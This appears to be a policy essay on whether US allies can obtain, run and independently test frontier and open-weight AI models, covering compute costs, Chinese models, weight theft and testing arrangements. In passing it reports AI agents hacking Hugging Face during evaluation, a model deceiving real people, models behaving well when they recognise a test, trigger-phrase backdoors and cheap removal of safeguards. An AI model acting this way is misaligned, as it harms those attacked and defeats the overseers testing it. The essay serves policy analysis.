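Running a large open-weight model takes a lot of memory but, by the standards of frontier AI, few chips. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. The memory they take up depends on how precisely the computer stores each one:

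- 8 bits: 2.8 trillion × 1 byte = 2.8 terabytes, or 35 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each
- 4 bits: 2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes, or 18 such chips

A working system needs more than this because it also has to store the conversations in progress, which can be very long when an agent is attacking a network. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips. Sixty-four H100s have 5.1 terabytes of memory, which leaves 2.3 terabytes after loading the weights at 8 bits, or 3.7 at 4 bits.

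The 4-bit version is cheaper to run, but storing each number less precisely can change how a model behaves, unless its developer trained it to work at that precision. Testers who want to know how a model behaves in a product should test it at the precision the product uses.

Isambard-AI, Britain's public AI supercomputer in Bristol, has about 5,400 chips and draws roughly 5 megawatts. Running one copy of K3 on 64 chips would take up just over 1% of the machine and use about 60 kilowatts. The whole machine could run more than 80 copies at once if it did nothing else.

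Training a frontier model takes far more compute. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a 100,000-chip cluster, which they call the working unit of frontier compute in 2026, costs $3–5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts, around 25 to 35 times as much power as Isambard-AI. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100 in a well-run cluster, 100,000 chips would complete 10²⁶ operations in about a month. Isambard-AI would need about a year and a half, and no other scientists in Britain could use it during that time.

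Britain could therefore test almost any open-weight model on computers it already has, but it couldn't train a rival to the largest ones fast enough to be useful. Frontier developers also run many experiments before the final training run, which adds to Britain's disadvantage.

### What governments have bought

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's public AI computing capacity grew about tenfold in the year after January 2025, largely because of the Isambard-AI supercomputer, and the government has committed £2 billion to a twentyfold expansion by 2030. A separate £1.1 billion hardware plan includes £750 million for a national supercomputer, planned for 2030. The government has also set up a £500 million fund for domestic AI companies. A group of British firms is training an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, due for release in late 2026.

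British testers could get both the weights and the full training records of a national model if the consortium agreed to share them. No American developer gives them that access. But the national model will be far from the frontier, so testers would learn more about how training shapes a model than about the risks of the strongest models.

The European Union has much larger plans. Its InvestAI programme, which is meant to raise €200 billion, would help pay for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. One would be large enough to train a capable model. But even five together would have fewer chips than Colossus 2, a single American site where SpaceXAI runs about 550,000. The gigafactories would also use imported chips, and European industry pays about twice as much for electricity as American industry.

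Japan has chosen a narrower goal. It is paying for some domestic models and computers as a fallback, while remaining part of the international supply chain. The programme is still large. Japan and the United Arab Emirates together account for over two-thirds of the national AI investment that governments have disclosed, according to the Center for a New American Security's Sovereign AI Index, as reported by Woodward and Rogoyski.

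The index also found that about 70% of the projects it tracks have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those are American. It concludes that countries which build national data centres to escape American cloud companies mostly move their dependence to another layer of American technology. That is a fair criticism of the gigafactories as an independence policy. It matters less to a testing institute, because installed chips keep working if their American supplier stops selling new ones. The institute would have trouble expanding and, after some years, replacing broken hardware.

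The US government can still make new chips harder to get. On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil because the chips might be diverted to China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Thailand is an American treaty ally, and Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration. The rule exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters, so an American cloud company can expand in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean public institute can.

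Allies could also use the US government's computers. Under the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, the Department of Energy is bringing its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data together in one platform for AI research. Access to it would help Australia and Britain, America's partners in the AUKUS defence pact, with joint research and tests too large for their own machines. It wouldn't help them in a dispute like the one in June, because the US government owns the computers and decides who can use them.

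### Swapping Washington for Beijing

China's leaders have made AI part of their diplomacy. The day after Kimi K3's release, President Xi Jinping promised cooperation across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new international AI organisation (Chatham House, *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3*, 2026). An ally that adopts Chinese models as a fallback also plays a small part in that diplomacy.

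The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, argues that China is deliberately fostering this dependence. It cites researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Some licences now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

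The committees set out to warn Americans about China, and their comparison with the telecoms company Huawei is only partly convincing. Huawei's customers needed its equipment, updates and engineers, but a government that runs K3 in its own data centre can keep using that version without Moonshot. It depends on Moonshot for the next version, and if Beijing withheld that, the government would still have a working model, though it would become outdated.

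Hidden behaviour is a more serious worry. The committees found that Chinese models can differ in their behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. For example, a developer could build in a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code when it sees a certain phrase. Testers who have the weights can use better tools to look for the backdoor, but they may still miss it. A government would be wise to start K3 on lower-risk work, such as summarising public documents, before letting it write software for the tax office.

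Allies now have an American alternative in Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026. It is the strongest American open-weight model on Raschka's measure, about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. That lag may be acceptable for an ally's public services if it lets them avoid a Chinese supplier. The ally's testers should study both models.

### Safeguards that anyone can remove

Open release helps attackers as well as testers. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its filters and withdraw the model. AISI notes that the developer of an open-weight model permanently loses these options, because anyone can keep a copy of the model and train it not to refuse requests.

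Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 and report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete cyberattacks without human help, as Claude Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison because it competes with Zhipu AI, GLM-5.3's developer. But CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and the House committees estimate that removing its safeguards would cost only a few thousand dollars in computing.

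In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the House committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

These dangers are a good reason to worry about releasing such models, but a weak reason for an ally's testers to avoid them. South Korea wouldn't have been safer if its government had declined to download DeepSeek's weights. Governments that use open models in public services have no provider filtering requests for them, so they have to build their own monitoring and keep the model away from systems it doesn't need.

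Gomes argues that restricting open models can make matters worse by pushing users towards informal channels and foreign providers that regulators can't see. He notes that researchers have also removed safeguards from closed models through ordinary paid fine-tuning, in one case with ten examples for less than $0.20, so closing the weights isn't enough to protect a model. But a provider that offers fine-tuning can inspect the training examples and cut off a customer, which nobody can do once the weights have been downloaded. Gomes would instead put controls into the chips, for instance so that they could attest to what they had run, but this wouldn't affect the millions of chips already in use.

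### American limits on Chinese models

K3's release prompted the Trump administration to consider making Chinese models harder for American companies to use. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, says officials were discussing regulatory pressure, procurement restrictions and security warnings, none of which would amount to a ban. In 2025, the Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which restricts American dealings with named foreign organisations.

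American companies disagreed over open models, and those on both sides had products to protect. On 22 July 2026 an association writing on behalf of 179 founders and companies asked the administration to preserve access to open models, with safeguards suited to how people use them. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM and others argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week.

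Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the administration had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation and had issued no comprehensive policy on it. The administration was relying on procurement bans, American competitors and the technical defences of companies such as Anthropic. Some Chinese developers do face American penalties. Zhipu is already on the Entity List, and on 21 October China's commerce ministry objected to American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

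No general ban on using Chinese open-weight models appears to have followed. On 20 November the House committees still described these models as widely used across the American economy. They recommended building an American alternative, tracking where companies use Chinese models, punishing illicit copying and working with allies on lasting rules.

Washington has gone further in limiting what Chinese developers can build. The November chip rule also requires licences for data centres abroad that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the new restrictions, along with OpenAI's and Anthropic's tighter blocks on distillation, are delaying models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.5. Even if no rule applies to allies directly, their fallback gets further behind the frontier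 if Chinese developers slow down and American open models don't catch up.

A future ban that applied only to Americans might still make models harder to get abroad, because many people download them from American platforms such as Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep the weights they have lawfully obtained and not to count on downloading them later. Storing them is very cheap, since at 8 bits per parameter K3 fits on one four-terabyte drive.

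With stored weights and a small share of a national supercomputer, an ally can evaluate open models more thoroughly than it has ever been able to evaluate a closed one, and no foreign government can interrupt the work. The ally's auditors benefit less from having the weights and computing time. The House committees say federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to harvest American models' answers, but an auditor who has only K3's weights can't reliably establish what Moonshot trained it on. The auditor would also need access to Moonshot's records and staff, which are in Beijing.

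A fallback may help allies most in constraining closed models, though they would learn nothing about those models from it. European regulators could more credibly threaten to take an American model off the market if hospitals and banks had practised switching to an open one. Their power over the open model would be limited to telling organisations in their own countries how to use it, because nobody can recall the copies that criminals have already downloaded.

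## Whether restricting allies' access makes the alliance safer

Allies can't learn how Claude or GPT behaves by testing an open-weight model, so it matters whether Washington has good reasons to withhold the closed models. Some of its reasons are strong. If China stole a frontier model, it could use it against every member of the alliance, and a British or German minister might sensibly accept less access in exchange for better protection. But this makes sense only if restricting allies' access makes theft or misuse less likely, and if allies gain more from it than they lose by giving up their own tests.

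### How models leak

Every organisation that holds a model's weights is another place to steal them from, and one theft is enough because nobody can recall a copied file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, advises developers to keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems and to give fewer people access to the weights.

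Trusted outsiders have leaked weights before. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. Neither leak did much harm, because the models weren't very dangerous, but a leak of Mythos 5 would be more dangerous.

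American developers may not be able to keep out a hostile state either. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale. Level 3 security can stop criminal gangs but not skilled hackers working for a government. Mehta, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both companies below level 3.

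Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its own August risk report, the company described sophisticated insiders and state attackers with previously unknown exploits as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said no frontier developer could stop them. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, had also said in October that the companies couldn't prevent a hostile country from stealing their models, according to Butcher.

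Foreign spies are interested in American AI labs. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies hadn't kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA to defend itself.

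All this makes a good case for better security at the developers, but a weaker one for keeping allies out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has a 20% chance each year of stealing a model from its developer and a 2% chance of stealing it from a well-guarded allied institute that holds a copy. If the two risks are independent, the institute's copy raises the overall chance of theft from 20% to 21.6%. A careless institute with a 20% risk would raise it to 36%. If the developer cut its risk to 2%, even the well-guarded institute would nearly double the overall chance of theft, to about 4%. So the argument against extra copies will get stronger as the developers' security improves.

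Most of the leaks that reporters and officials have described in 2026 came through the developers and their customers. Members of an online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, when AISI was apparently its only user abroad. Anthropic also accidentally exposed nearly 2,000 files of source code for about three hours, according to Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*. OpenAI briefly showed some customers a menu of unreleased models, and at least a few tried one. Neither mistake exposed any model weights.

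China can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the model. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of using distillation on an industrial scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillation works through customer accounts, so denying AISI access to a new model does not prevent it.

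### A head start for defenders

A model that finds software flaws is most useful to defenders before attackers have anything like it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, reports that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month with Mythos Preview than in all of 2025. It argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into American infrastructure.

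Anthropic would benefit commercially from the policies it recommends, because they would hold back its Chinese competitors. The Firefox result is still good evidence that a head start is valuable. But the essay's goal is for the United States and its allies to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China, which is a reason to restrict China rather than allies. The White House's reason in September was narrower. It wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models.

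That order of events leaves allies less time to repair their systems before attackers catch up. Suppose attackers need six months, which is within AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag at hacking. American defenders who get a model on the first day have six months to make repairs, while an ally that waits three months, as ENISA did for Mythos 5, has only three. Some American repairs help the ally in the meantime, because a German who uses Firefox gets the same fixes as an American. But the repairs an American bank makes to its own network don't protect a bank in Frankfurt.

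Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a country can end up without the best models for defence while its attackers have something nearly as good. Attackers have also used the best closed models directly. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent to target about 30 organisations, by telling it the work was defensive security testing. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, though only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

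James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic policy, thinks the June order was irrelevant to the threat. He says that at least four other countries are as good as the United States at hacking, or nearly as good, and that China has announced two or three programs that find software flaws about as well as Mythos. If he is right, the order denied China very little. He also thinks the danger from AI was exaggerated. That view is harder to defend now that GPT-6 Astra has broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run.

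A rule based on nationality is also much better at excluding allies than spies. The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, points out that a user can fake a location with a commercial VPN, and that nothing in the June order stopped an American from passing a model's answers to a foreigner. A Chinese intelligence officer would be willing to use either workaround, while a government institute in Paris would obey the rule.

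Giving allies only the filtered version of a model can also hamper their defence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models. Their requests contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which they ran on their own machines. An allied hospital or ministry under attack could easily have the same problem.

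### Which allies, and how many testers?

Some allies are riskier partners than others because they differ in how well they protect secrets, how strictly they enforce export controls and how closely they work with China. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United Arab Emirates had to accept limits on its cooperation with China to get its AI partnership with the United States. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (2026), Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Singapore's national model and the Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen, a model from China's Alibaba. This is weak evidence of a security problem, since a government can run Qwen on its own computers without sharing anything with Alibaba.

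These differences are a reason to judge allies one by one. The June order instead treated Britain, which has shared intelligence with the United States since the Second World War, the same as every other foreign country.

Another argument for restriction is that one strong testing institute may be better than several weak ones. Few people can test a frontier model well. If ten governments each hire a handful of them, the ten institutes may all run the same public benchmarks, while a single institute with the combined staff could design new tests. Each extra institute also takes up the developer's time and has to protect its own accounts and records.

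This is a reasonable argument for having fewer testers, but it doesn't imply that the remaining one should be American. If the allies chose one tester on resources alone, they might well choose AISI, which the White House asked companies to keep waiting.

### What a second government adds

AISI's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). This shows that the institute does useful work, but it is unclear how many of these vulnerabilities American testers would have found without it. The July incident is more specific evidence. AISI discovered, partly by accident, that Mythos 5 would deceive real people, after several other groups had already tested the safeguards on the same underlying model.

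The other reason to have a second government test models is that the United States has interests of its own. It buys frontier models for its military, promotes their export and wants its companies to beat China's. Its officials therefore have some reason to play down a fault in an American model, and may have reason to exaggerate one if they are in a dispute with its developer. The R Street Institute notes that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February, and that the June order came while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court.

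American test results may still be unbiased, since CAISI's staff can do honest work under an administration with strong commercial and political interests, but it is hard for anyone outside the government to check. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing how well models can hack. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to give key documents about the framework to Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them and reached an agreement with the government in September. An ally that can't run its own tests has to trust results from a process whose rules it may not be able to read.

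Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could be an "honest broker", since neither AI superpower created it. But Britain has its own interests. AISI depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests, and the British government hopes the country's AI-testing industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. A more realistic view is that Britain and the United States are both biased, but in different ways. A fault that embarrasses the American government may not embarrass the British one, so the two are less likely to hide the same faults.

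### When two testers miss the same hazard

A second tester helps less when both testers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose American and British testers each miss a certain kind of hazard 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If they always fail on the same models, both miss it 30% of the time, and the second tester adds nothing.

The truth could easily be somewhere in between. Suppose that 20% of hazards are impossible to find with the access the company provides, perhaps because they appear only in a version that neither tester receives. Each tester would then have to miss 12.5% of the remaining hazards to have the same overall miss rate of 30%, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. Both testers would miss the same hazard in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² ≈ 21% of cases.

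| Relation between the testers' errors | Both miss the hazard | Share of the first tester's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9% | 70% |
| One hazard in five is invisible to both | 21% | 29% |
| Identical | 30% | 0% |

For testers who use the same methods and company-provided access, the result is probably nearer 30% than 9%. A model that recognises a test and behaves well may fool both. If the developer gives each a week, neither has time to design anything new. The British and American institutes also share tools. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that evaluators in several countries, including the United States, use Inspect, the open-source testing software that AISI wrote. Sharing it saves money and makes results easier to compare, but a mistake in a shared test would mislead everyone who ran it.

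The institutes' work isn't identical, however. AISI builds its own simulated networks, and each institute can draw on its own government's secrets. Their staff also have different hunches about what to try, which matters a good deal when trying to make a model misbehave. For example, Amazon's researchers found their Fable 5 jailbreak after AISI and the other pre-release testers had attacked the same safeguards. Anthropic says the jailbreak was narrow, so this isn't a clear case of the earlier testers missing something, but it suggests that another group can find something new.

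The same numbers can be used to assess the argument for a single strong tester. If errors are independent, a merged institute would have to cut its miss rate from 30% to below 9% to beat two separate ones, which would be a large improvement to expect from doubling its budget. If one hazard in five is invisible to every tester, even an otherwise perfect single tester would miss 20%, barely better than the 21% that two ordinary testers miss together. Better access can make those hazards visible, but more money can't. It would help more to give one institute tools for studying the model's internals and have the other look for different problems, with neither seeing the other's results until both have finished.

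A second tester also adds false alarms, which this calculation leaves out. If each tester wrongly flags 10% of safe models, and their errors are independent, together they will flag 19%. Developers will then face more unnecessary delays. Finding a hazard reduces the danger only if the developer or a government acts on it.

### Does denial lead allies to build their own?

Critics of restriction often say it backfires because allies respond by building their own technology. Satellite navigation, encryption and nuclear weapons all give this claim some support, but none is a very close match for frontier AI.

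Until May 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and it kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis. European governments approved their own system, Galileo, in 2002, and it began offering services in 2016. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of denial was enough to make even close allies duplicate the system. But Europe also built Galileo for the jobs and the technology.

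Europe's satellite navigation system, Galileo, lost little of its usefulness by being late, because satellite navigation was about as useful in 2016 as in 2002, whereas an AI model that arrived fourteen years late would be worthless. Europeans also never needed American permission to test GPS, because anyone at a known location can check whether a receiver gives the right position.

Britain's experience with Galileo gives the claim less support. After Britain voted to leave the European Union, the EU barred it from security work on Galileo's encrypted signal for governments. Britain planned its own satellite system, which would have cost billions of pounds, but dropped the plan in 2020. When a friendly power restricts access, an ally may build an alternative or decide that one would cost too much.

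In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. American companies sold foreigners versions of their software with weak 40-bit keys, one of which a French computer scientist, Damien Doligez, broke in about eight days in 1995. Programmers abroad could write strong encryption themselves from published research, and the United States largely abandoned the controls by 2000. That year it chose an algorithm by two Belgians as its new encryption standard, after an open competition in which experts from many countries had tried to break the candidates.

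The weak export versions also made Americans less secure. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could force many modern browsers and websites to fall back on the old export-grade keys. Selling allies a weaker AI product could also backfire, although a filtered model wouldn't necessarily create the same kind of flaw.

The comparison with 1990s encryption works well for open-weight models, which anyone can copy, but badly for closed ones. A good programmer with an ordinary computer could write an encryption program then, but rebuilding Mythos 5 from a published paper would take a huge cluster of chips and a great deal of unpublished know-how.

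**Nuclear weapons.** British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs, and in 1944 President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that their countries would keep working together after the war. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which stopped the US from sharing nuclear weapons information with any other country. British ministers secretly decided in January 1947 to build their own bomb. Britain tested it in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958 Congress changed the law to allow sharing with allies that had already made substantial progress, and the two countries have cooperated on nuclear weapons ever since.

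Britain is the best example of an ally that lost access, built its own bomb and then regained access. But it might have built the bomb even if it had kept access, since ministers wanted the status it would bring and in December 1945 had approved a reactor to make plutonium. Its scientists also knew a great deal about the American design. And Britain needed to catch up only once, because a bomb stays dangerous for decades, while an ally that matched today's best AI model would have to catch up again within months.

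The nuclear case also provides the best historical evidence for the security argument. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist whom Britain had vetted and sent to work at Los Alamos during the war, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb. But Americans who worked there, including Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, also spied for the Soviet Union, so excluding the British wouldn't have kept the secret.

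For AI, allies have so far mostly looked for substitutes instead of building rivals. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that denying models to hostile states pushes everyone else towards Chinese open-weight models, though they accept that the case for denial "deserves a fair hearing". They point to three releases just after the June order. China's Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the next day, Rio de Janeiro's city government followed with a model built on Qwen, and Japan's Sakana AI advertised its model as free from the risk of export controls.

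They say none of this was a coincidence. That is more plausible for the advertising than for the models, since a competitive model takes a long time to train. They also cite OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of the use of its top models in 2026. Most of that growth probably came before the June order, so low prices are a better explanation than fear of losing access.

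American chip controls on China don't settle the matter either. Graylin and Rosenwasser think that three years of controls pushed China to develop cheaper models, and that the gap narrowed. Anthropic replies in its essay that China was spending heavily on its own chip industry long before the controls, and cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Both could be true, since Chinese developers can make better models while Chinese factories fall behind. But China is a rival with a huge state budget for AI, so its response is weak evidence of what Belgium or Australia would do.

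Denying allies access is therefore likely to make them buy from more suppliers and keep Chinese models as a backup, but unlikely to produce a European or Japanese equal to Claude. This may be worse for the alliance than if they built such a model. The West gained a second satellite navigation system when Europe built Galileo, but it would gain nothing new if an ally moved its public services to Qwen.

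### Using a model and testing it

Most arguments for restriction concern access for using a model rather than testing it. A bank, ministry or software company wants to run the model all day on real systems, with many employees who might misuse it or lose their passwords. A testing institute doesn't need to deploy the model. It needs the model for a few weeks and can limit access to a small group of vetted staff on isolated machines.

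Testers need a more dangerous version of a model than most users get, because they have to switch the safeguards off. This makes each tester's account more valuable to a spy than an ordinary customer's. But an institute with hosted access, which AISI seems to have, holds no model weights, so a spy who stole its login could use the model only until the developer noticed and closed the account. The institute's records would stay useful to a spy for longer, since they may list methods of getting past the safeguards. The institute can protect these records the way governments protect other secrets.

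The patching argument barely applies to testers, because American companies can patch their systems just as quickly while AISI tests the same model in London.

A stronger objection to allied testing is that tests can go wrong, and more testers mean more chances for an agent to escape. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it had had "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models", according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). AISI's own tests got out of control the same month. But this objection concerns how well an institute contains the models, not which country it is in. Washington could reasonably refuse a tester with a badly isolated network, as long as it held CAISI and the companies to the same standard.

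The security argument for restricting access does apply to testing in a few situations, such as when an institute requests a full copy of the weights but can't protect them as well as the developer does, or when a model has discovered something dangerous that nobody has had time to fix. On 2 December the National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects data around the world, according to Faisal. If a new model can reproduce such a discovery, anyone who tests it with the safeguards off might learn how to break that encryption. Washington would have a good reason to limit access to such a model to very few people for a while. But allied governments and banks rely on the same kinds of encryption, so they would need to know about the danger early enough to replace that encryption, even if they had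 to wait for access to the model.

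## Proposals for guaranteed allied access

Washington may sometimes have good reason to delay an ally's access to a model, but the ally will want to know in advance which reasons count, who decides, and what access its testers can keep during the delay. Several writers have proposed ways to settle these questions, ranging from a new American agency to a frontier model that a group of allies would build for about $500 billion.

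Most of the proposals aim to keep a service running rather than to get it tested. The wider debate has the same emphasis. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, many middle-sized countries worry mainly about dependence and market concentration, and often see dangers such as rogue AI agents as remote. A guarantee based on those worries could keep a hospital's AI service online while AISI still waits for access to test the next model.

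### A review agency set up by Congress

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the June order on the lack of a trusted process for checking a claim that a model is dangerous. Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy reportedly passed his researchers' findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the Commerce Department sent its letter within about a day. It is still unclear whether anyone outside Amazon had checked the findings.

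Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency that would treat every developer alike and have emergency powers designed for the job. In the Fable 5 case, such an agency might have reproduced the jailbreak, tried the same tasks on rival models and ordered a tighter filter while the model stayed online. He also wants the agency to have proper funding, safeguards against industry influence and a path towards mutual recognition with allies.

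In trade, mutual recognition usually means that two countries accept each other's tests, so a company doesn't have to test the same product twice. The United States and the EU have committed to pursuing such an agreement on cybersecurity, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. For frontier models, Washington could use mutual recognition to argue that an American test makes a British one unnecessary, and allies would lose the second tester. Governments would do better to recognise each other's testers. Each would accept that the other's institute is competent and secure enough to receive a new model, and both institutes would then test it.

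Allies could begin without Washington by coordinating with each other. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Looking ahead* (2025) suggests that the EU's AI Office and AISI align how they measure risks and set thresholds. Each could then recognise the other's measurements without exchanging sensitive findings or company secrets. Governments would also have to agree which institutes qualify for access. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* lists China among the countries that now have such an institute, and Washington would be very unlikely to send Mythos 5 there.

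An agency of this kind would probably help allies most with auditing. It would have to record its evidence, and allied governments could ask to read that evidence instead of choosing between a company's account and an anonymous official's. Allied testers would gain early access only if the law provided for it, and allies would have no veto over the agency's decisions. The agency would probably cost at least tens of millions of dollars a year, which is Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for a national testing capacity.

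Critics will expect the industry to capture the agency, or a president to politicise it. Rasser replies that the present system is already open to capture, since officials can act on a company's unvalidated claim. This is a good answer to the worry that an agency would make things worse, but an agency might not have prevented the June order. An official in a hurry could still use export controls, which are faster, unless Congress also stopped the Commerce Department from using them in this way.

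### Trusted partners and standing assurances

Allies asked for something quicker at the G7 summit in Evian. The Jerusalem Post reported that representatives of several countries raised wider access with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, around the opening dinner. *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026) describes a scheme in which "trusted partners" outside the United States could use the advanced models to strengthen their cyber defences. President Macron argued that this was in America's interest because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment. He expected progress within weeks.

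The partners could be countries or companies, and the choice matters for testing. If Washington approved companies one by one, a French bank might get Mythos 5 while France's testers did not, whereas approving France would at least let the French government put its testers first.

Woodward and Rogoyski go further and propose negotiating standing assurances like those that countries use to secure supplies of energy and weapons. These would include published criteria for restricting a model, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies. In June, allies would have known from the criteria what Lutnick had to establish, and consultation would have let AISI report its findings from testing Fable 5's safeguards. An exemption could have let AISI check the new filter while the ban lasted.

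They also suggest that developers build schemes to preserve access for cybersecurity agencies, critical infrastructure operators and incident responders in allied countries when everyone else loses it. Testing institutes aren't on that list, but adding them would take few resources because they need only a few accounts. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, shows how to limit the risk, with time-limited access and a matrix that relates kinds of access to security risks.

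Woodward and Rogoyski don't expect diplomacy to be enough. Besides an open-weight fallback, they want organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states. For an ally, meeting that preference would mean using a Chinese supplier. They estimate that national computers for running open-weight models would cost tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

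These assurances would help with evaluation more than with auditing, unless consultation included a right to see the evidence. They would give allies a say before Washington restricted a model, but would not give them the power to restrict one themselves.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. This is their answer to the objection that June was an aberration and that allies should not build a diplomatic system around 18 days. The September request to withhold models from AISI supports their argument, although the White House used a different tool. A harder problem is that allies may not believe the assurances. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves write that assurances are "never fully credible", and think the problem is worse for AI than for satellite navigation because private companies own the models.

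### Buying American AI on better terms

An ally has the most bargaining power before it signs a large contract. *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation paper by Anton Leicht and three co-authors, calls for an American programme to coordinate exporters, negotiate with governments and finance sales to treaty allies and important neutral countries. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* advises buying governments to sign framework agreements with the developers. These agreements would cover direct supply to the government and set guarantees and conditions for the developers' contracts with the country's companies.

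Leicht separates three risks that such agreements have to deal with:

| Risk | Leicht's comparison | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier raises prices or sells a weaker model | A predatory software company | Freedom to switch between suppliers |
| The supplier diverts scarce computing power to other customers | The oil cartel OPEC | Suppliers in several places, and some domestic computers |
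| The supplier or its government cuts off the service | Russia | Secure national data centres for sensitive work, and a weaker model from a close ally |

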